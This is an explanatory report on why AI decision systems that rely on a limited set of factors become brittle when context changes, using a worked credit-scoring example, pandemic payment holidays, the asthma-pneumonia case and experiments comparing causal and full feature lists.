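# Brittleness of AI decision systems that rely on a limited set of factors when the context changes

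## What it means to rely on a limited set of factors

An AI decision system uses facts about a case to make a decision, or a recommendation for the person who decides. In *Tutorial*, an overview of safe and reliable machine learning, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) name bank loans, incarceration, clinical care and hiring among the uses. Every such system works from a limited set of facts. It may decide well for years and then start to fail when conditions change, a weakness engineers call brittleness. This happens because something outside the set has begun to matter, or because a fact inside it no longer means what it did.

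In this report, a factor is a piece of information that a system can take as input (called a *feature* or *covariate* in machine-learning papers), and the factor set is all the factors that a given system can take. A weight is how much, and in which direction, a factor moves the output. The context is the conditions under which the system decides, such as place, period, policy, population and equipment, whether or not anyone records them.

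### From factors to a decision

Suppose a British lender scores applicants on three factors: yearly income, debt, and payments missed in the last twelve months. Every applicant starts with 50 points. The system adds one point for each £1,000 of income and subtracts one for each £1,000 of debt and 15 for each missed payment. The lender approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £8,000 and has missed one payment scores 50 + 30 − 8 − 15 = 57, so the lender refuses the loan. Without the missed payment, the applicant would score 72 and get the loan.

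A training program set these weights by finding the numbers that best separated the people who repaid the lender's old loans from those who did not. Real scoring is more elaborate but follows the same outline. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) describes how lenders reduce a credit history to averages, maxima and counts over fixed windows of time, then feed these into a scorecard model, increasingly a large collection of small decision trees. The model returns a score, which the lender compares with a cutoff. Even if the world changes, the weights stay the same until somebody retrains the model.

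### Why the set is limited

The set of factors is partly limited on purpose. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, bases its scores on payment history and credit use. According to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), this can systematically lower the scores of marginalized groups with lower or less reliable incomes. Regulation limits the factors further. A standard way to satisfy bank supervisors is to guarantee that a larger exposure, such as a bigger overdue balance, never improves the score. According to Tan, this rule forces the lender to leave out some informative statistics, including the trend in a borrower's balances and the time since the last breach.

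Other facts are missing because nobody recorded them. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) list limits on data collection, privacy constraints and measurement error as causes. The invented lender has no data on whether an applicant's employer is about to close, and more training on the same three columns will not supply it.

Training can also narrow the set of factors, so that a model with forty factors in its input relies on only four. If two factors carried nearly the same information in the training data, training may put most of the weight on one and very little on the other. If a factor never varied in that data, the model had no way to learn its weight.

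### The lender during payment holidays

In April 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders, asked firms to let customers hit by the pandemic put off payments on personal loans for up to three months, and later for up to six. The FCA's *Personal loans and coronavirus* (2020) defines a payment holiday as one in which the firm lets the customer pay nothing, or less than usual, "without considering them to be in arrears". Firms were not to report a worsening status to the customer's credit file. The FCA set the same rule for mortgages.

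Suppose the invented lender keeps its old weights. In 2019, an applicant with £30,000 of income, £8,000 of debt and three skipped payments would have lost 45 points for those payments and scored 27. In 2020, the same person skips three payments with permission, so the file shows none and the score is 72. The factor has changed meaning, because the column used to count payments that did not arrive and now leaves out those a firm excused.

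Recording the holidays as missed payments would not have made the weight of 15 accurate either. The guidance let people take a holiday if they reasonably expected difficulty, so a skipped payment in 2020 was probably a milder sign of distress than one in 2019. Lenders still disliked having no record of the holidays. *Consumer Finance Association questions fairness of hiding payment breaks from credit files* (Alternative Credit Investor, 2020) reported that Helen McCarthy of the association, a trade body for short-term lenders with an interest in fuller files, said "masking" the holidays undermined the reliability of credit reports. In September 2020 the FCA announced that mortgage borrowers' files would reflect any support given after 31 October, so that lenders would have "an accurate picture", according to *Virus Support Will Hit Mortgage Borrowers' Credit, FCA Says* (Law360, 2020). By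 late November, with new restrictions in force, the regulator had extended the holidays and kept them out of the files after all.

The same effect can be measured in American student loans. When the government paused payments in 2020, it also marked loans that were already delinquent (though not those in default) as current. The median credit score of the borrowers with these loans rose from 501 to 575 within a year, according to the New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025). Payments resumed in late 2023, but missed payments were not reported to the credit bureaus for another year, by the end of which 9.7 million borrowers were behind on more than $250 billion of debt. When reporting resumed, the recorded delinquency rate rose from below 1% to nearly 8% in one quarter, and more than 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers lost over 100 points each, according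 to the New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025). These figures show that scores changed with the reporting rule, but not how many bad loans followed. The previously delinquent group's median score stayed in the subprime range (below 620), where many lenders would have refused them anyway.

A policy of this kind can also distort the outcome that a lender uses to check its model. In Tan's data on American mortgages, default rates were 0.68% for loans made in 2020 and 1.00% for loans made in 2021, against 0.83–0.89% before the pandemic, although unemployment had reached 14.8%. House prices were booming and unemployment fell back within months, so the lack of a large rise in defaults may be partly real. But payment relief had also changed how distress appeared in the records, and Tan does not guess the direction of the resulting error. A lender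 that compared its predictions with those defaults could have concluded that its model was still working well.

In 2019, whether an applicant's employer was still trading hardly mattered to the lender, since nearly everyone's was. It matters a great deal in 2020, when restaurants have shut, but the lender's data has no column for it. A waiter and a civil servant with the same income, debt and payment record both score 72. The employer's status is an omitted factor, which means that it affects the outcome but is not in the factor set.

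A change in context can also make the weight on a recorded factor, such as income, wrong. Income earns one point per £1,000 because last year's pay was a good guide to next year's in the years that supplied the training data. Now that firms are cutting hours and jobs, it is a poorer guide, and the right weight might be half a point. That would lower the applicant's score from 72 to 57, and the lender would refuse the application. A stale weight is one that was right in the training context but is wrong in the present one. Weights often become stale because the link between an omitted factor and a recorded one has changed, and a short formula gives the size of the error.

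The FCA still let lenders use other information, such as what applicants told them or what their bank accounts showed. Suppose the lender adds the question "Are you on a payment holiday?" to its form and passes the answer to the model. None of the old loans contain a yes, so the answer has zero weight, and the applicant who answers yes still gets 72. The answer is an unused factor, meaning a relevant input that the system does not act on. Retraining may give the new column a weight, though not necessarily a good one. Tan trained a model on mortgages from the boom and tested it on loans from the 2007–2009 crisis. Adding two public economic series as plain input columns made its ranking of the crisis loans worse.

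### Changed inputs and changed relationships

X stands for the values of the factors and Y for the outcome, which here is whether the borrower defaults. P(X) describes how common each combination of values is among applicants. P(Y|X) is the probability of default for applicants with a given combination.

Inputs change when P(X) differs from training but P(Y|X) stays the same, which is called covariate shift or X-shift. For example, the lender opens a branch in a university town and its applicants are younger and poorer, but they repay as often as earlier applicants with the same three numbers. The relationship changes when P(Y|X) itself differs, which is called concept shift or Y|X-shift. The same three numbers then go with a different rate of default. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a system facing changed inputs meets unfamiliar cases of the same task, whereas a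 changed relationship changes the task itself.

A changed relationship is the harder case, partly because the old data may hold little information about it, as *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) stresses. If the lender merely has more young applicants than before, it can retrain its model with more weight on its old loans to young borrowers, provided there were enough of them. But loans repaid before a lockdown don't show how people repay during one.

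The other reason is that the lender can see today that its applicants are younger, but learns that they have stopped repaying only when the loans go bad. In the Brazilian credit data behind *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022), the outcome to predict was whether a consumer would fall 30 days behind on a debt in the next three months, so a lender would make months of decisions before it could reliably check any of them. The inputs in those data were drifting from the start of the series, well before Covid, so a change in the inputs alone would have been a poor warning.

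In tables of records, the relationship between inputs and outcomes often changes, largely because the data leave out variables that affect the outcome. For example, among loan applicants with a score of 72, 2% might default if their employer is trading and 20% if it has closed. If 1% of them work for a firm that closes in an ordinary year, the group's default rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 2.2%. If that share is 30% in the pandemic year, the rate is 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20%, or 7.4%. The risk at a score of 72 has more than tripled because the mix of applicants has changed, which the lender cannot see, even though neither kind of applicant has become riskier.

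Whether a relationship has "changed" therefore depends partly on what the system records. Reddy and colleagues describe the general case, in which the system omits a factor U that affects both X and Y. Closures are such a factor when they increase both people's debts (X) and their defaults (Y). A shift in P(U) can then change P(X) and P(Y|X) together, even though P(X, Y|U), the pattern among people with the same U, stays fixed.

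A lender can partly make up for an omitted factor by using a proxy, which is a recorded factor that carries information about the omitted one. Salary deposits in a bank account would give the lender some information about closures, and Reddy and colleagues show that adding proxies can help a model when the omitted factor shifts. Proxies can also fail. Missed payments were themselves a proxy for financial distress, and the payment holidays weakened that link.

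### Brittleness and plain inaccuracy

Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance outside a narrow set of conditions, often with no warning. The lender's program, for example, prints 72 in 2020 as it did in 2019, with no sign that anything has changed. A model that is wrong about one applicant in four under all conditions is inaccurate but not brittle, and its owner can measure the error and allow for it. Accuracy under familiar conditions is a poor guide to brittleness. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), the accuracy of 12 language models on static questions did not predict how brittle they were when the context flipped. The measured rate of brittleness also varied by subject, averaging 32.4% on safety scenarios and 15.1% on commonsense questions.

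Developers usually test a system by setting aside part of their data, training on the rest and measuring accuracy on the part they kept back. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that both parts nearly always come from the same source, so the test doesn't show how the system performs under conditions the data don't cover. He also doubts that "brittle" is the right word for neural networks. The image classifiers of 2020 failed on more than one in a hundred pictures even with familiar data, far too often for a safety-critical system, and in his experiments performance declined gradually as the inputs became less familiar. These results are a good reason not to assume that performance drops suddenly when nobody has measured it.

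How brittle a model appears also depends on the measure used. For models that rank cases, researchers mostly report AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (here a borrower who defaults) above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tan's baseline model scored 0.885 on mortgages like those in its training data and 0.857 on the crisis loans, a small drop given that the default rate differed sevenfold. But AUC measures only the order, so if every applicant's risk tripled, it would stay the same, while the lender's cutoff of 60 would let through three times as many defaulters.

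### What each kind of evidence can show

A theoretical result shows what must follow from its assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but only for changes the experimenter chooses. Studies that compare formulas with human judges on the same cases may reveal little about how either performs when conditions change. Observing systems in use shows the size of real failures, but their cause is often disputed because several things usually change at once. Case reports prove that a failure can happen, but don't show how often it does. Tests of detection and repair hold only for the kinds of change tested. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* drew on a survey of 26 banks with about 88% of British bank assets, and over a third of banks reported that the pandemic had hurt their models, according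 to Finextra's *Bank machine learning models hit hard by Covid*. This suggests the problem was widespread, but the banks' reports don't establish how much worse the models got, or why.

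## Why an omitted factor makes the learned weights wrong

A training program chooses the weights for the recorded factors that best predict the outcome in the old data. If an omitted factor also affects the outcome and tends to move together with a recorded one, the recorded factor's weight includes part of the omitted factor's effect. The predictions stay good as long as the two keep moving together. Economists call this error in the weight omitted variable bias. For a model that adds up weighted factors, a few lines of algebra give its exact size.

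### The formula

Suppose the lender wants to predict Y, the amount a borrower will repay, from X, the borrower's income. Repayment also depends on U, the security of the borrower's job, which the lender does not record. All three are distances from the average in the training years, so zero stands for a typical borrower of those years. The true relationship is

Y = aX + cU + noise

Here a is the effect of income when job security stays fixed, c is the effect of job security when income stays fixed, and the noise is everything else, which is unrelated to both.

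Job security has a part that moves with income and a part that does not, so U = dX + e, where e is unrelated to X. The number d is the average rise in job security for each extra unit of income. It equals Cov(X,U)/Var(X), the covariance of the two (how far they move together) divided by the variance of X (how much incomes vary). The equation describes a pattern among borrowers and does not imply that income causes job security. Putting it into the line for Y gives

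Y = (a + cd)X + (ce + noise)

Nothing in the second bracket is related to X, so the best weight that any training program can find for income is

learned weight = a + c · Cov(X,U)/Var(X)

The extra term is zero only if job security has no effect on repayment or is uncorrelated with income. A larger sample doesn't shrink it, because it isn't a sampling error. In the training context, the weight is still correct for prediction, because no other weight on income would predict repayment better. It becomes wrong when Cov(X,U)/Var(X) changes, even if a and c stay the same.

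### A worked example

Suppose a = 2 and c = 3, and X, e and the noise are independent, each with variance 1. In the years covered by the training data, better-paid borrowers also tended to have safer jobs, with d = 0.5. The program learns a weight of 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) is 10, of which 9 comes from the part of job security that income does not predict and 1 from the noise.

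Then a recession hits the best-paid industries hardest, and d falls to −1. The right weight is now 2 − 3 = −1, so among the new applicants a higher income goes with lower repayment. The lender still uses 3.5, which is off by 4.5. This adds 4.5² = 20.25 to the error and brings it to 30.25. A model that included job security would have learned the weights 2 and 3, and its error would be 1 in both periods.

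Incomes (X) have the same distribution as before, with the same average and spread, so a monitor that compares new applications with old ones detects no change.

Income itself contributes 2, so it might seem that the lender should have used that weight from the start. The table gives the mean squared error of each choice as the link between income and job security varies.

| Model | d = 0.5 (training) | d = 0.4 | d = 0 | d = −1 |
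|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight, 3.5 | 10 | 10.09 | 12.25 | 30.25 |
| Causal weight, 2 | 12.25 | 11.44 | 10 | 19 |
| Weight refitted in each context | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Income and job security both recorded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The causal weight predicts worse than the learned weight in training and after a small change. The learned weight adds 9(d − 0.5)² to the unavoidable error of 10, and the causal weight adds 9d², so the causal weight is better only when d is below 0.25. A lender who expects next year to look roughly like last year is better off keeping the learned weight, even though it misstates the causal effect. At d = −1 both weights predict poorly, but the error is 19 with the causal weight and 30.25 with the learned one.

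An omitted factor can also make predictions less accurate when it has no link to a recorded one. Suppose d is zero throughout, so that 2 is the right weight in every period, and average job security falls by one unit. Predictions are now 3 too high on average, and the error rises from 10 to 19. The constant is out of date. It plays the same role as the 50 points that every applicant started with in the lender's scoring system.

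### Models that are not straight lines

Most scoring models are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the same thing happens to them. The probability of an outcome given X is an average of its probabilities given both X and the hidden factor, weighted by how common each value of the hidden factor is at that X. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* writes this as P(Y|X) = E[P(Y|X,Z)], where Z is the hidden factor and the average is taken over P(Z|X). The lender's default rates of 2.2% and 7.4% at a score of 72 were two such averages.

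The usual remedy for changed inputs is to reweight the old cases to resemble the new ones, but this can fail completely when a factor is missing. In the worked example, incomes have the same distribution in both periods, so reweighting leaves the weight of every old case unchanged. A lender who used the reweighted cases to estimate next year's error would get 10, but the actual error is 30.25.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study this gap for models that work on text. A text model can lack a factor in two ways. The factor may lie outside the text, such as who wrote it. Or it may be in the text, plain to a human reader, and get lost when the model turns the text into a list of numbers. Lin and colleagues compare a "short" model, which uses only those numbers, with an imaginary "long" one that has the full text and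 the outside facts as well. They then bound how far a reweighted estimate of the error in a new context can be from the truth:

(bias)² ≤ ρ² · C_Y² · C_D² · σ² · ν²

C_Y measures how much the omitted factors would help predict the model's loss (its penalty for wrong answers), and C_D measures how much they would help explain the difference between the two contexts. The term ρ measures whether those two contributions coincide. σ² describes how badly the short model predicts the loss, and ν² describes how unequal the reweighting is. Both σ² and ν² can be calculated from data.

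Because the terms multiply, an omitted factor causes no bias if it is unrelated to the loss or is distributed alike in both contexts. This resembles the linear formula, where the effect c multiplies the link. The data do not determine ρ, C_Y and C_D, since calculating them would require the missing factors. Lin and colleagues suggest judging plausible values by comparison with factors the analyst has. This is reasonable, though an unrecorded factor may be much stronger than any recorded one.

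### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known real instance dates from the mid-1990s, when a research project compared machine-learning methods for judging how likely a pneumonia patient was to die. The aim was to send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admit high-risk ones to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate, according to slides by Caruana (2017), who worked on the project. But the team decided against using them on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum.

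The reason was a rule from another program, which was trained on the same records and produced rules that people could read. According to this rule, a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account, describes how the team showed the doctors the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk for someone with pneumonia, so most of these patients had probably gone straight into hospital, or even intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and tend to seek help sooner.

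An invented example shows how the sign can flip. The risk of death is 12% for a patient without asthma on an ordinary ward, asthma adds 6 percentage points, and intensive care subtracts 10. If 90% of patients with asthma get intensive care, 12 + 6 − 9 = 9% of them die. If 20% of the other patients get it, 12 − 2 = 10% of them die. A model without a column for intensive care therefore learns that asthma lowers the risk by one percentage point. The formula gives the same result, 6 − 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = −1. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, the patients with asthma who are sent home get no intensive care, and their risk is 18%, twice what the model predicts.

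This case is worse than the lender's because the model could fail without a recession. Acting on its output would have broken the link between asthma and intensive care on which its weight for asthma depended. Adding treatment as an input would not have been a simple fix, because the hospital needs the score before anyone has decided on the treatment.

The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, since it was trained on the same records, but nobody could find the pattern by inspecting the network. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, argue that people must be able to understand and edit a learned model in fields like medicine. The case is limited as evidence. The explanation was the doctors' judgement, which they qualified with "probably", and there is no count of patients harmed because the team caught the rule in time.

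### What a list of causes can guarantee

Asthma raises the risk of death under equal care, just as income raises repayment when job security stays fixed. That suggests a strategy: use only factors that cause the outcome, give each its causal weight, and ignore everything that merely goes along with it. A theorem supports this. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the theorem and the two assumptions it needs:

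- The factor set contains every direct cause of Y.
- The mechanism that produces Y from its causes is the same in the new context. The causes themselves may change by any amount.

If both hold, the causal weights have the smallest worst-case error of any weights, over all the changes anyone could make to the factors. In the worked example, when income and job security are both recorded, the weights 2 and 3 leave only the noise, so the expected squared error is 1 whatever happens to either factor. If the weight on income were 2.1 instead, the prediction for an applicant with an income of 100 would shift by 10, raising the expected squared error for that applicant to 101. This error grows without limit as income rises.

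Without job security in the data, the guarantee no longer holds. The causal weight of 2 on income alone gave an error of 19 at d = −1, and it isn't the safest choice either. If the lender knows only that d will lie between −1 and 0.5, the weight with the smallest worst-case error is 1.25, halfway between −1 and 3.5, the best weights at the two ends of the range. Its error is 15.06 at either end. The weight 2 would be right if incomes were set by lottery, since that would remove any link between income and job security, but few lenders operate under such conditions.

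The other assumption can fail even when the data record every cause. Reddy and colleagues use the example of predicting which American households receive food stamps. Each state has its own eligibility rules, so a household with the same income and number of children may qualify in one state but not in another. The prediction goes wrong whether we call this a changed mechanism or, equally reasonably, say that the rule is itself a cause of the outcome and is missing from the data.

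Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only worst-case performance. For mild changes, other weights can do much better, as the old weight did at d = 0.4. *Unsupervised domain adaptation under hidden confounding* (2024) handles this trade-off with an adjustable setting. At low values, the predictor may absorb the effect of hidden factors, which helps in domains similar to the training data. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) defines a stricter kind of invariance that is meant to hold despite such hidden factors.

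Nastl and Hardt found that models using every available factor beat models using only the causal ones in all 16 of their prediction tasks. They do not dispute the theorem, but they doubt that real tabular data often meet its assumptions. The asthma case suggests that one of these assumptions, that the data contain every direct cause of the outcome, is hard to meet.

### A theory of why more factors help

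Reddy and colleagues try to explain such results with their hidden factor U, whose distribution differs between domains. They conclude that a model should learn a separate relationship for each domain, and that looking for one that holds everywhere is not enough.

Their argument uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. A vertical bar means "given": I(X;Y|E) is the information that the factors carry about the outcome once one knows the domain, E. The prediction is Ŷ. Their Proposition 4.1 breaks down the information that the prediction carries about the outcome:

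I(Y;Ŷ) = I(X;Y|E) − ½I(X;E|Y) + ½I(Y;E) + ½I(X;E) − ½I(Y;E|X) − I(X;Y|Ŷ)

The four halved terms describe how domains differ. For instance, I(X;E) measures how much the inputs change between domains, and I(Y;E|X) measures how much the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. The last term measures the information in the factors about the outcome that the prediction doesn't capture.

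This equation is an identity. The model computes Ŷ from X, so Ŷ carries the information in X about Y, minus whatever the model failed to use: I(Y;Ŷ) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Ŷ). There are two textbook ways to bring the domain into I(X;Y):

I(X;Y) = I(X;Y|E) + I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|X)

I(X;Y) = I(X;Y|E) + I(X;E) − I(X;E|Y)

Averaging the two gives the proposition. It is therefore true of any data, and we cannot learn anything about hidden factors from it alone.

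Proposition 4.2 makes a real claim. If U affects both X and Y, and X affects Y (or Y affects X), then the four halved terms cancel, which leaves

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(X;Y|E) − I(X;Y|Ŷ)

If that were so, the way to predict well would be to extract as much information as possible within each domain. Reddy and colleagues use this argument to justify domain-specific relationships.

When X affects Y, the proof relies on two inequalities. The first is I(X;E|Y) ≥ I(X;E). The reasoning is that fixing the outcome, which depends on both X and U, makes X and U informative about each other and opens a path from X through U to the domain. The second is I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;E|X), because fixing X partly blocks a path between the outcome and the domain.

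Rules about open and blocked paths can show whether two quantities may be related, but not how strongly. Holding the outcome fixed opens a path, but the outcome also carries information about U, which leaves less for X to reveal about the domain. Which effect is larger depends on the numerical values involved.

The inequality fails in a small example. Half of the borrowers live in a state where 90% have secure jobs, and half in a state where 10% do. Income matches job security (high with secure, low with insecure) for 90% of borrowers. Repayment also matches job security (repaid with secure, not repaid with insecure), with a probability of 91% if income matches it and 89% if income does not. Income and repayment are therefore both noisy copies of job security, and income also has a weak effect on repayment. Knowing a borrower's income gives 0.320 bits of information about which state they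 live in, but only 0.080 bits if we already know whether they repaid. The inequality holds only if the second number is at least as large as the first.

The conclusion of Proposition 4.2 also fails. Suppose the model predicts repayment whenever income is high. Its predictions match income exactly, so they keep all of income's information about the outcome, which is 0.342 bits. Within each state, income carries only 0.102 bits, but under Proposition 4.2 the two figures should be equal. The same failure could occur if job security were a continuous quantity that mattered only by being above or below a threshold.

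The two expansions of I(X;Y) imply that I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|X) always equals I(X;E) − I(X;E|Y). One of the inequalities requires this shared value to be zero or more, and the other requires it to be zero or less. Assuming both therefore means assuming that the value is zero, which is the result to be proved.

*When Shifts Happen*, the slides by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, repeats the argument. It gives the same inequalities, calls the result Theorem 2, and adds no condition that would exclude the example. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a follow-up by the same group, builds on the equation. The measurements in the 2025 paper don't support the argument either. They put the changed relationship in a hospital readmission dataset at 2.03, but a yes-or-no outcome cannot carry more than one bit, so something is wrong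 with the estimates.

In the abstract of their published paper, Reddy and colleagues still claim to have proved that generalization requires domain-specific relationships. The advice to use such relationships can be sound without Proposition 4.2. In the worked example, a model trained on equal numbers of cases from both periods learns a weight of 1.25 and has an error of 15.06 in each period. Using separate weights of 3.5 and −1 for the two periods reduces the error to 10.

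But a model with separate weights for each period needs an input that identifies the period, and incomes look the same in both. Reddy and colleagues illustrate their theory with an easier case, in which the average of U differs between domains and shifts X with it. Y rises with X within each domain, but a straight line through the pooled data slopes downwards, an effect called Simpson's paradox. When they gave the model the average and spread of X in each domain, it recovered the upward slope, because those summaries identified which domain a case came from.

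### Proxies for the omitted factor

Reddy and colleagues' Proposition 4.3 concerns adding proxies for U that do not themselves cause the outcome. If a proxy provides information about the outcome that the other factors and the domain do not, it follows from the definitions that adding it increases the information available within each domain. The claim that a proxy also makes the relationship more stable between domains has weaker support and is best read as a tendency, because the proof relies on what conditioning "usually" does to mutual information.

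The worked example shows this tendency. Suppose the lender can observe how regularly an applicant's salary arrives, and that this equals job security plus an independent error with a variance of 1. Training at d = 0.5 now gives income a weight of 2.75 and salary regularity a weight of 1.5, and the training error falls from 10 to 5.5. When d drops to −1, the error rises to 10.56, compared with 30.25 for the model without the proxy. The weight on income is still out of date, but less so, because the model now estimates job security partly from salary regularity instead of from income alone.

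Relying on a proxy adds a risk, because the proxy can fail. If the bank feed breaks and the column reads zero for everyone while the economy stays the same, the error is also 10.56 (the match is a coincidence), slightly worse than the 10 of a lender who never had the feed. Reddy and colleagues accept that no finite set of factors or proxies can completely remove the ambiguity that hidden factors create.

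### When the missing factor turns up later

Sometimes a factor is missing from the old data but present in the new. This can happen even when no distribution has changed. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023) study this problem in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*. They define out-of-variable generalization as using data from old settings to improve a prediction in a new one, when no old setting recorded all of the new setting's variables together.

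Their example has two medical laboratories. Lab A, in a hospital, records each patient's lifestyle (X₁), a blood test (X₂) and whether the patient has a disease (Y). Lab B, a research lab, records the same blood test and the patient's genes (X₃), but has no diagnoses. Lab B wants to predict the disease from the blood test and the genes, using what lab A has learned.

For any blood test result, lab A's best predictions averaged over lifestyles must equal lab B's averaged over genes. Guo and colleagues prove that this condition is far too weak to determine lab B's model. If the genetic measure averages zero, for example, lab B can add any multiple of it to its predictions without changing the averages. Lab B's model can therefore be arbitrarily far from the truth and still fit everything lab A found.

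Lab A's errors still contain some information about the effect of genes, because genes affect its patients even though it does not record them. If the outcome is a straight-line function of the genetic measure, then lab A's error for a patient is the effect of genes multiplied by how far that patient's genetic measure is from the average, plus noise. Without noise, lab B could divide the spread of those errors by the spread of the genetic measure, which it can observe, and get the size of the effect. With noise, the spread alone is ambiguous, just as the lender's error of 10 might come from an omitted factor or from bad luck. Guo and colleagues therefore use further features of how the errors are distributed. They assume that the causes are independent of one another and that the noise is additive and follows a bell curve. They present the method as a proof of concept and do not claim that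 it is robust enough for real use.

It also needs the missing factor to have varied in the old data. The genes of lab A's patients varied whether or not anyone measured them. The lender's new question about payment holidays is a harder case, because the old errors contain no information about the effect of a holiday.

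## Experiments that compare few factors with many

Researchers can't work out by algebra whether a lender is safer with a few well-chosen factors or with everything in its files, because the answer depends on how relationships change in real data. They can test it directly by training the same kind of model on a short list of factors and on a long one, then counting each model's mistakes in a new state, hospital or group of people.

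### Sixteen tasks and three lists of factors

In 2024, Nastl and Hardt compared models that use few factors with models that use many on 16 yes-or-no predictions, training about 42,000 models for their main results. The tasks include predicting whether a person has diabetes, whether a household receives food stamps and whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly. Fourteen come from TableShift, a public collection of datasets whose records are grouped into domains such as regions, schools or types of health insurance. The models are trained on some domains and tested on the others.

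For each task, Nastl and Hardt drew up three lists of factors, each containing the one before:

- The causal list has only factors that almost certainly affect the outcome, and that the outcome could hardly affect in return.
- The arguably causal list adds factors that may affect the outcome, and those where the influence probably runs both ways.
- The full list has every factor in the data, including consequences of the outcome.

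The researchers sorted the factors using published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice. For diabetes, the causal list has four factors: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The arguably causal list has 17, including obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking. Those were left off the causal list because people often change their habits once they have the disease, and treatment can change their weight. The full list of 25 adds consequences of diabetes, such as high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke. The four-factor list is much more cautious than one a clinic would use, since few doctors would leave obesity out of the causes of diabetes.

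The table shows the length of the lists for seven of the tasks. The last column gives the shift gap, in percentage points of accuracy, that *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reports for a well-tuned tree model that uses all factors.

| Task | Domains differ by | Causal | Arguably causal | All | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer correct | School | 9 | 13 | 15 | −34.5 |
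| Public health insurance | Disability status | 8 | 16 | 19 | −14.5 |
| Hospital readmission | Admission source | 5 | 42 | 46 | −5.9 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4 | 17 | 25 | −4.5 |
| Voting | Region | 8 | 36 | 54 | −2.6 |
| Food stamps | Region | 12 | 25 | 28 | −2.4 |
| Income | Region | 4 | 15 | 23 | −1.3 |

The most lopsided comparisons come from intensive care, where the full list has 7,491 factors and the causal list five.

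Nastl and Hardt tried boosted decision trees (large collections of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for changing domains. They tried 50 settings for each method on each list and chose among them by accuracy on held-back cases from the training domains, so the new domains did not affect the choice.

### The longer list did better

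The full list won all 16 tasks in both the training domains and the new ones, but only "up to error bars", so some of the wins could be ties. The size of the wins also varies a great deal. The chart of accuracy in the new domain spans about one percentage point for diabetes, from 82.5% to 83.5%, and about 20 points for income, from about 60% to 80%.

The arguably causal list also beat the causal list in every task, again within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models using the causal list did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone, so those comparisons are weak evidence about whether causal relationships are stable.

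The causal models started from a lower level, and they did not lose less performance when the context changed. The shift gap was clearly smaller for the full list than for the causal list in seven tasks. The causal list had the smaller gap only for deaths in hospital, where its models predicted the majority outcome for everyone. The gaps for the full list and the arguably causal list were indistinguishable in 15 of the 16 tasks.

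The hospital result shows a weakness of the shift gap as a measure. A useless rule that predicts survival for every patient has a small gap wherever death rates are similar. The gap can also be large when no weight is outdated. If 95% of borrowers repay in one state and 85% in another, a rule that predicts repayment for everyone is ten points less accurate in the second state, although it uses no factors. In the TableShift experiments, the size of the gap correlated at about 0.7 with the change in the outcome's base rate. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reports that this change and accuracy in the training domain together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy in the new domain. Many of these gaps may therefore reflect changes in base rates more than outdated weights.

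Five tasks included factors that were consequences of the outcome. Used alone, these factors predicted no better than a constant answer in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domains. Yet adding them to the causal factors improved accuracy in the new domains in all five tasks. A factor that is nearly useless alone can still help to separate cases that look the same on the other factors.

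Nastl and Hardt checked whether they had missed a better short list by drawing 500 random subsets of the factors for each task and looking for any that clearly beat the full list. They found a few, all in the task about pupils' answers, and all of them left out the skill that the question tests (rounding, for example). Removing that factor improved predictions for new schools. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this result, since some skills are harder than others and the skill is therefore one of the clearest causes in the study. Perhaps a skill is hard in a school that has just begun to teach it and easy in one that taught it last year. This task also has the largest shift gap in TableShift.

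Software that searches for causes did no better than the experts. A standard program, the PC algorithm, returned any causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. In the unemployment task, these included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is a result of being unemployed. In the eight tasks where they could run, training methods that look for relationships common to all the training domains never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal list.

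Nastl and Hardt offer a partial explanation for why long lists succeed. If two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and those proportions differ only in the recorded factors, the best possible predictor for one domain is also the best for the other. This is the case of changed inputs. A good model with enough data comes close to the best predictor, and dropping a factor only moves it further away.

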